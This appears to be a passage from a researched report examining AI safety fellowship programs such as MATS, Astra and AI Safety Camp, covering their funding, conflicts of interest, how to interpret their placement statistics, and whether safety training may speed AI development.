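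The appeal worked, and Ellen later reported that the camp had found enough money for back pay, salaries for the tenth edition and some stipends for people in low-income countries. That edition drew 405 applications, 65% more than the one before. Ellen said donations for the eleventh came in faster, but the 24 donors gave only $45,115 of the $300,000 goal. This was enough for 25 projects, but about $25,000 too little to pay a third organizer.

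Ellen thought that the camp didn't fit Open Philanthropy's grant programs, which favored university courses and people selected for exceptional promise. Open Philanthropy had also turned down a short application in early 2023 to replace the frozen FTX money. Ellen suspected that publicly criticizing Open Philanthropy for supporting AI companies hadn't helped. Ellen also repeated a second-hand claim that another organization, which Ellen didn't name, had to adopt research topics that Open Philanthropy's staff liked. The camp's organizers refused to do this. Linsefors gave a simpler explanation, that money had become scarcer for everyone in AI safety since FTX failed. She added that a camp open to many kinds of project will always include many that any one evaluator dislikes.

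Others thought funders might have had good reasons not to fund the camp. One commenter put the chance of this at more than 30%, asked whether anyone had written the case against the camp, and doubted Ellen's ability to tell good research from bad. Oliver Habryka, who had evaluated the camp for a funder, still thought well of the grants to earlier camps but found the newer project leaders much worse. He had considered funding only the projects he liked, but there were so few that he recommended against funding the camp at all.

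Austin Chen, the founder of Manifund, gave $1,000 to Ellen's appeal for the eleventh edition. He said he didn't give more because he disliked the polarizing effect of campaigns to stop or pause AI, which Ellen's part of the camp supports, and was unsure what to make of Linsefors's departure. Another critic thought the $300,000 goal made small gifts seem pointless, and that announcing a last camp would become less convincing with repetition. Even The Field Building Blog's *Why AI Safety Camp struggles with fundraising*, a January 2025 essay that praised the camp's track record, suggested that the organizers could do more to answer donors' concerns.

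Ellen replied to Chen that only about five projects in each of the last two editions had aimed to stop or pause AI, while about five times as many had other aims. Linsefors said she was leaving because she was tired of organizing. Elsewhere, she acknowledged that Ellen's public image put some donors off, but said the camp wouldn't exist without Ellen and that worried donors could give anonymously. She also argued that the camp deliberately sets a low bar, which lets in people MATS would miss, and that MATS later admits some of them. Lucius Bushnaq, who gave $5,500, said funders had doubted the camp since its first edition and had been wrong every time.

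Bushnaq's example only partly answers Habryka's doubts, which were about the camps after 2021. Bushnaq took part in the sixth edition, in spring 2022, but has said that, unlike in later editions, established mentors proposed the projects. Some of the other warm testimonials are about the third and fourth editions, before the decline Habryka described. Marcel Mir's account is more relevant because it is about the ninth edition. Mir joined after a master's degree in law, worked on a proposal about copyright and AI training data that went to the EU's AI Office, and then got a policy job in Brussels. But people who gained little from a camp rarely post about it on its fundraising page.

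The funders' refusals are also weak evidence. The organizers say the same person evaluated the camp for both SFF and the Long-Term Future Fund, so the two rejections were little more than one opinion. They also say the evaluator was too busy to look closely.

### Relying on one funder

Programs funded by Coefficient Giving can plan further ahead and spend less time fundraising than AI Safety Camp. They also get advice from the funder. Kairos, for example, thanked Asya Bergal and the rest of Coefficient Giving's capacity-building team for pushing it to be ambitious and for "substantially shaping" its new strategy.

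Bergal is also one of 13 Coefficient Giving employees among the 34 strategy and governance mentors listed for Astra. Coefficient Giving and Constellation have been close for years. In 2023, Good Ventures' *Constellation — Coworking Space* recorded a $3 million grant for Constellation's office and disclosed that some Open Philanthropy staff worked there. Fellows benefit from mentors who know which projects are short of people and money, and grantmakers see fellows' work firsthand. But when Coefficient Giving decides whether to give Astra another grant, it is judging a program in which its own staff are mentors. Fellows who think Coefficient Giving's strategy is mistaken may also hesitate to say so in writing.

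A dominant funder can influence research without giving orders. When Ryan Kidd gave money to PIBBSS in 2024, he noted that the large funders had been turning toward applied work, and thought PIBBSS would benefit from more varied donors. Gavin Leech, another supporter, wrote under PIBBSS's appeal that it usually had less than a year's funding, despite pursuing uncertain work that takes years to produce results. A program that short of money has good reason to propose whatever its main funder already likes. After criticizing Open Philanthropy, Ellen resolved to word such criticism more carefully in future.

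This dependence may ease, since *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* expects Longview to direct about $350 million in 2026 and the OpenAI Foundation about $250 million. But the OpenAI Foundation owns a large stake in OpenAI, so a program that replaced its current funder with the foundation would then depend on a funder with a financial interest in an AI company.

### People with several roles

Kidd runs MATS and is also a regrantor for Manifund, which gives him a budget to award to projects of his choice. He gave PIBBSS $25,000, the minimum it needed to receive any money through its appeal, so that other donors would have time to consider it. He wrote that he didn't believe he had any conflict of interest. That is mostly fair, because PIBBSS competes with MATS for applicants and donors, and Kidd had little to gain by helping it. But he could have mentioned that Adam Shai, whose work he cited as a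 reason for the grant, was about to become a MATS mentor. Chen approved the grant for Manifund while "generally deferring" to Kidd's judgment, so the approval was a weak check on his decision.

Kidd has disclosed more in other cases. For a grant to Catalyze, which helps people start AI safety organizations, he wrote on Manifund that he was its unpaid adviser, that one of its team had been a MATS fellow, and that it wanted to use the offices of LISA, whose board he was on. He added that funders might judge MATS by what its former fellows achieved through Catalyze. When he supported a study of the impact of AI safety organizations, a group that includes MATS, he called his conflicts of interest "obvious" and paid only part of the cost, partly to reduce them.

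The argument for letting insiders award grants is that they can act faster than a large funder. Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* (2026) gives the example of Timaeus, a research group that started in August 2023 with $143,000 from Kidd, Evan Hubinger and two others. It later merged with another organization and received $160 million, Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant. Manifund chose this example to raise money, so it is weak evidence about the average grant.

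Approval from a few people can help a project raise money. Manifund (2025) thought that public comments from Kidd and Hubinger had probably helped Timaeus raise more from SFF, and noted that many of Manifund's regrantors that year had once been its grantees. Hubinger was also the mentor in the MATS pilot that Kidd attended. An applicant whom none of these people know may get much less consideration for an equally good idea.

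Kidd also reportedly advises Pivotal, and a program director at Longview reportedly sits on MATS's board, though neither tie is confirmed. If both are true, Kidd has a say in a program that competes with his own, and Longview, one of the field's largest funders, has someone on staff who owes a duty to MATS. MATS publishes its conflict-of-interest policy, bylaws and whistleblower policy. It is unconfirmed whether Coefficient Giving's staff stay out of decisions on grants to Constellation while they mentor its fellows, so a donor considering Astra may want to ask.

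## How to judge the programs' placement records

A placement rate is the share of former fellows who hold a job of a stated kind at a stated time. Most of the programs publish a figure that looks like one. Many of these figures come from recruitment pages, such as Constellation's *Astra Fellowship Empirical Stream*, which don't explain how the figures were collected.

| Program | Published result | Who it covers | What it counts | Date |
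|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATS | About 80% | Alumni, at a time when 446 fellows had taken part | Working "directly in AI safety/security" | Call for summer 2026 |
| MATS | 78% | 72 alumni of the first four rounds | Alignment or control work, including internships and independent research | 2024 |
| Astra | Over 80% | First cohort, size not given | Full-time AI safety roles | 2026 |
| LASR Labs | 90% | Alumni of earlier rounds, number not given | Having "gone on to work" in AI safety or security | 2026 |
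| SPAR (Kairos) | About 80 people | All of Kairos's programs, total not given | Full-time roles at core AI safety organizations | 2026 |
| Pivotal | Reportedly about 70% | Fellows, number unconfirmed | Continuing on an extension | Unconfirmed |
| AI Safety Camp | 22 jobs and at least 13 founders | All camps up to then | Positions at a list of organizations | By January 2024 |
| ERA, PIBBSS | Named alumni, no confirmed rate | – | – | – |

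Pivotal's figure includes fellows on extensions, who may still have no job when the extension ends. It therefore isn't a job rate, and it depends partly on how many extensions Pivotal can pay for. Named alumni, such as Adam Shai at PIBBSS, show how well a fellow can do, but not how many fellows do that well.

*Do AI safety talent programmes work* (Laura Thomas-Walters, 2026) examines what 17 programs publish about their results, including all of these except Pivotal. Thomas-Walters is an evaluation specialist who was new to AI safety and had no stake in any of the programs. Only two of the 17 gave a response rate for the survey behind their claims, and none compared its fellows with similar people who hadn't taken part. The highest numbers tended to appear in advertisements and fundraising appeals, while programs that published full reports, such as MATS, gave lower ones.

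### Who is in the denominator, and who is missing

Kairos doesn't say how many people took part in its programs, so readers can't turn its figure of 80 into a placement rate. SPAR alone has taken hundreds of fellows, so 80 may be a small share. Constellation doesn't give the size of Astra's first cohort. If it had 20 fellows, each would account for five percentage points of the placement rate.

AI Safety Camp's organizers compiled a list of successes rather than surveying every participant. Arb Research's *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp* (2024) quotes the list and puts the number of past participants at 249. If no one appears on the list twice, about 14% of participants had found a job or founded an organization. The organizers probably missed some people, and they gave no dates, so some of those jobs may have ended.

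Even when the denominator is clear, a placement rate is uncertain if some alumni don't reply. For example, if a program writes to 100 former fellows and 63 of the 70 who answer have safety jobs, it might report a rate of 90%. The true rate could be anywhere from 63%, if none of the other 30 has a safety job, to 93%, if all of them do.

The same calculation for MATS's 2024 survey gives a much wider range. The 72 people who answered were 46% of the alumni, so there were about 157 alumni. About 56 respondents were doing alignment work, so the true share was between 36%, if none of the other alumni were, and 90%, if all of them were. Neither extreme is likely. People who have left a field have less reason to answer questions about it, so the true share was probably below the reported 78%.

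MATS surveyed its alumni again in the third quarter of 2025 and got 123 responses. According to an unsigned analysis, successful alumni were more likely to respond, so the results are an upper bound. The analysis's table and commentary give different figures for how many respondents worked at safety organizations, so neither figure is worth quoting.

Kairos avoided the problem by using an AI agent, rather than survey replies, to find people in its records who now had full-time safety jobs. Staff then checked each match by hand. The count is probably too low, since the agent will have missed people who leave little trace online. The method is still better than an opt-in survey, and Kairos could make the result much more useful by publishing how many people the agent looked for.

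### What counts as a safety job, and when

MATS's 78% combines 49% who were working or interning on alignment or control with 29% doing independent research. Some independent researchers have grants and do important work, while others are between jobs. One respondent had applied for safety jobs for years and found living on short grants too stressful. If a donor counts only the 49%, the possible range for all alumni falls to 22–76%. MATS gives no such breakdown for its newer figure of 80%.

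LASR Labs counts people who have "gone on to work" in the field, which could include someone who took a safety job and left it. Its examples range from Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behavior, to the EU's AI Act office and Coefficient Giving, so an applicant who wants a research job would need to ask how many alumni got one. Kairos is stricter and counts only full-time jobs at organizations it considers committed to AI safety. Because the definitions differ, comparing LASR Labs's 90% with Kairos's 80 people can't show which program does better, even leaving aside the missing denominators.

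The date of measurement can change the result as much as the definition. Of the fellows on MATS's spring 2024 extension, 61% were working full-time on AI safety within five months of the program. The later figure of about 80% covers alumni in general, some of whom had had four years to find a job. The extra time probably explains part of the difference, but the groups also contain different people. A program that has grown quickly has many recent alumni, so its overall rate may fall even if each round does as well as the last.

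Kairos also reports that the participants it considers most promising, perhaps the top tenth at SPAR, now take about five to nine months to start doing useful work, down from one to three years. An ordinary applicant will probably take longer. Thomas-Walters suggests checking everyone 18 months after the admission decision, which would at least let readers compare programs of different lengths.

### What fellows would have done anyway

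A high placement rate may just mean that a program chose people who would have succeeded anyway. If 90 of 100 fellows get safety jobs, but 60 of them would have got one without the program, its counterfactual effect (the difference it made) is 30 placements.

Nobody knows how many fellows would have done just as well without these programs. MATS asked its alumni, and 78% said that their publication "possibly" or "probably" wouldn't have happened without it. But "possibly" covers a lot of doubt, and alumni can only guess what they would have done otherwise. MATS also found that 30% would have come without a stipend. Thomas-Walters considers this perhaps the most significant finding in the survey, because people that keen would probably have found their way into the field anyway. That is plausible, but someone willing to work unpaid may still need a mentor. The finding is stronger evidence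 that MATS could lower some stipends than that the program didn't help those fellows.

Kidd replied that MATS mainly tries to get good people into safety work sooner. By that standard, the places given to the 60 fellows in the example weren't wasted. If the program brought each of them into the field six months earlier, the field gained 30 years of work in total. In MATS's survey, 10% of alumni said the program had sped up a publication by more than six months, and 14% said by one to six months.

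If a fellow takes a job that an equally good applicant would have filled, the fellow benefits but the field doesn't grow. None of the 17 programs has published anything on this. Thomas-Walters suggests asking hiring managers who the other finalists were and what they would have done without the fellow. The answers would matter most for junior research posts, because strong junior applicants seem easier to find than experienced managers. They might also show a benefit that placement rates don't measure, since a competitive fellowship does some of an employer's screening.

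Thomas-Walters proposes testing a program's effect on fellows by comparing those who barely got in with applicants who barely missed out. If chance largely decides which of them get in, a later difference in their careers is probably due to the program. Economists call the formal version of this a regression discontinuity design. Programs already hold the application scores, and jobs and publications are mostly public, so the study wouldn't need a survey, but it would need past applicants' consent or another legal basis for using their data.

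Chance does seem to play a large part. In another unsigned analysis, apparently by MATS (2026), application data explained between 8% and 34% of the variation in mentors' later ratings, depending on the round. A standard coding test predicted who got in but not how highly mentors rated them. But these results probably understate how much an application reveals, because mentors rate only the people they work with, who are more alike than the whole pool of applicants.

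The simplest form of the study would be hard to run at MATS, because it has no single cutoff for admission. In summer 2026, MATS used a combined score to choose which empirical applicants reached the last stage, but mentors then made their own rankings. The 63 or so people on the waiting list would make a better comparison group. But some of them will have joined ERA or LASR Labs instead, and the study would then measure how much better MATS is than its competitors. That difference could be small even if fellowships help a great deal.

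Others objected that the study would look at the wrong people. A commenter from ML4Good, which runs AI safety training camps, said that its courses exist mostly for the best three of about 15 participants, and that studying people near the cutoff would reveal nothing about those three. Thomas-Walters answered that the best applicants are the most likely to succeed without a program, but neither of them had data. Most rounds are also too small for a reliable result, so several programs would have to pool their records.

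Kidd was objecting to a different proposal, from a commenter who wanted MATS to admit some of its strongest applicants at random. He said that mentors volunteer their time and insist on choosing their own fellows, and that the most important results take 6 to 18 months to appear, which is a long wait for someone who expects human-level AI within a few years. Those are good reasons not to run a lottery, but they don't apply to a study of old applications, which would require nothing from mentors.

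Kidd also said that Coefficient Giving had done several detailed investigations of MATS but never published them. MATS's *Impact Analyst* (2026) advertises a job measuring what happens to fellows and concedes that the organization's understanding of its impact is "more qualitative than it should be".

### What Arb Research found at AI Safety Camp

Arb Research, a consultancy, came closest to studying this question from outside. The camp's organizers commissioned the assessment, which Sam Holton and Misha Yagudin wrote. Arb's two directors, Yagudin and Gavin Leech, had attended the camp, and they and the organizers commented on a draft. Holton, who led the work, had no connection with the camp. Even so, Remmelt Ellen, one of the organizers, thought there was enough reason to treat the result with some caution.

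Arb's survey reached only 24 people, so the team also looked up 101 participants from the fourth, fifth and sixth camps, whether or not they had answered. The team found 21 who had published nothing on AI before the camp but did so afterward, not counting their camp project or work that followed from it. It then removed people with earlier research experience in AI or related fields. That left eight, or 7.9% of the 101, who had plausibly changed direction because of the camp.

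Four of the 24 survey respondents called the camp pivotal. That is 17% of respondents, but only 1.6% of all past participants if none of the others changed direction. Holton estimated the share at 5–10%, with 70% confidence, and was surprised it was so high.

Holton assumed 100 participants a year and a budget of $60,000 to $300,000, which gives a cost of $6,000 to $60,000 per new researcher. The camp quoted a narrower range in its appeal, $12,000 to $30,000, by pairing the small budget with the low success rate and the large budget with the high one. There is little reason to prefer those pairings. At a success rate of 1.6%, the cost would be $37,500 to $187,500.

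Looking people up was a good decision because it reduced the survey's bias toward people with strong opinions. But counting publications misses people who do useful work without publishing, and Arb included some AI publications that weren't about safety. Arb also had no comparison group, and acknowledged that people who join the camp are already interested in AI safety and might have entered the field anyway. Jan Kulveit, a commenter, objected to treating all the camps as one program when their formats and leaders had differed so much. Holton agreed that the early camps were different, and said this was why he trusted the figures from the three online ones. The camp has since grown a lot, so those figures are a weak guide to its current rounds.

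In comments under Arb Research's assessment, Kidd mostly argued that the same method wouldn't suit MATS. He thought that without MATS, many fellows would have applied for grants, moved to a city with other researchers and hoped a mentor would answer their emails. Arb had also compared the cost of producing a researcher with the cost of funding an existing one for a year. Kidd called this a false equivalence, because somebody has to train researchers before anyone can fund them. He added that Arb had left out an important benefit, that mentors learn to lead research too.

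Linda Linsefors, then an organizer of the camp, accepted Kidd's account of MATS but disagreed that the camp is an earlier stage of the same process. The camp's participants vary widely in experience, and a person may lead a project one year and join somebody else's the next.

Kidd also noted that some people attend AI Safety Camp and then MATS, which makes it hard to divide the credit. For example, the camp's list includes two founders of Apollo Research. MATS also names Apollo among the startups its alumni founded, and one alumnus told MATS that Apollo wouldn't exist without the program. A donor who added up the two programs' successes would count Apollo twice.

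Programs' self-assessments can be useful when they include failures. The best example among the eight programs is Nora Ammann's public account of PIBBSS's disappointing first two years. In MATS's 2024 survey, one respondent called the experience slightly negative overall, and another said that preparing a research proposal and a short talk took a lot of time away from research. AI Safety Camp reported that one participant in the eighth or ninth edition regretted joining. These cases don't show how often a program fails people, but an applicant can learn more from them than from another list of employers.

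### Whether training speeds up AI development

A placement rate counts every safety job as a good result. Arb made the same assumption but warned that it would be wrong if safety research increased the risk from AI. The programs and their critics disagree most about jobs at AI companies. AI Safety Camp's organizers reportedly count jobs at OpenAI as net negative, while Constellation lists OpenAI first among the places where Astra's alumni work. LASR Labs gives readers a better idea of what its alumni do at OpenAI by naming the dangerous capabilities evaluations team.

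Ellen's position follows from a belief that nobody can make artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at most mental work) safe. On that view, safety staff can only help a company build something it shouldn't. Linsefors thinks the problem can probably be solved, but only with more time, so she supported both technical research and projects to slow AI down.

When Kairos announced its $50 million grant, a commenter asked how it would keep the people it trained from helping AI companies move faster. If a shortage of safety work is slowing the companies down, more safety work will speed them up. That could make things worse if the world mainly needs political action.

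The main reply came from someone who runs a university AI safety group and doesn't work for Kairos. They said that Kairos screens for people who care about the risks, encourages them to think about whether to work at AI companies, and supports policy work too. They also argued that safety is so neglected that training one safety researcher would probably be worth it even if Kairos accidentally trained one capabilities researcher as well. (Capabilities researchers make AI systems more powerful.)

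The commenter wasn't satisfied and asked what would happen if AI progress needed nine capabilities researchers for every safety researcher. An invented example shows why the two sides disagree. Suppose there are 900 capabilities researchers and 100 safety researchers, and a program adds 50 of each. The ratio falls from 9 to 1 to about 6 to 1, which looks good for safety. But if companies can easily hire capabilities researchers and lack only safety researchers, the 50 new safety researchers allow companies to hire 450 more capabilities researchers.

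The commenter's model fits some kinds of safety work much better than others. Research that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also improves the product, but a test that delays a dangerous release does not. Kidd has pointed out that the field still disagrees about whether reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains models on people's ratings of their answers, was good or bad for safety. The technique made language models both easier to control and far more useful to customers.

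Kidd discussed this blurred line between safety and capabilities work on The Cognitive Revolution. The field's main plan is to use AI to speed up safety research, but some critics think any AI good enough to help would already be dangerous. Kidd replied that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, helps with software engineering without being dangerous, though he accepted that this might not convince people who think alignment requires serious research judgment. His answer to the worry about danger is reasonable, but it doesn't settle the worry that safety work also speeds up AI development, because companies can use the same tool to build their next model.

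MATS's 2024 survey offers a little evidence about where fellows go. Only one of the 72 respondents (1.4%) reported working on capabilities. MATS later listed three such alumni from those rounds, including two who had answered too late for the statistics. Two worked at Anthropic on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from huge amounts of data, and one of them also worked on alignment. The third worked at a startup incubator, helping companies meant to improve AI safety. Alumni chose these labels themselves, so someone on a company's alignment team would normally count as a safety researcher even if their work mainly improved the company's products.

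Programs could make this easier to judge by reporting which teams their alumni join. The commenter wanted Kairos to go further and seriously try to encourage people to quit if they decide their work is making things worse, and doubted that the field had a good record of encouraging this.
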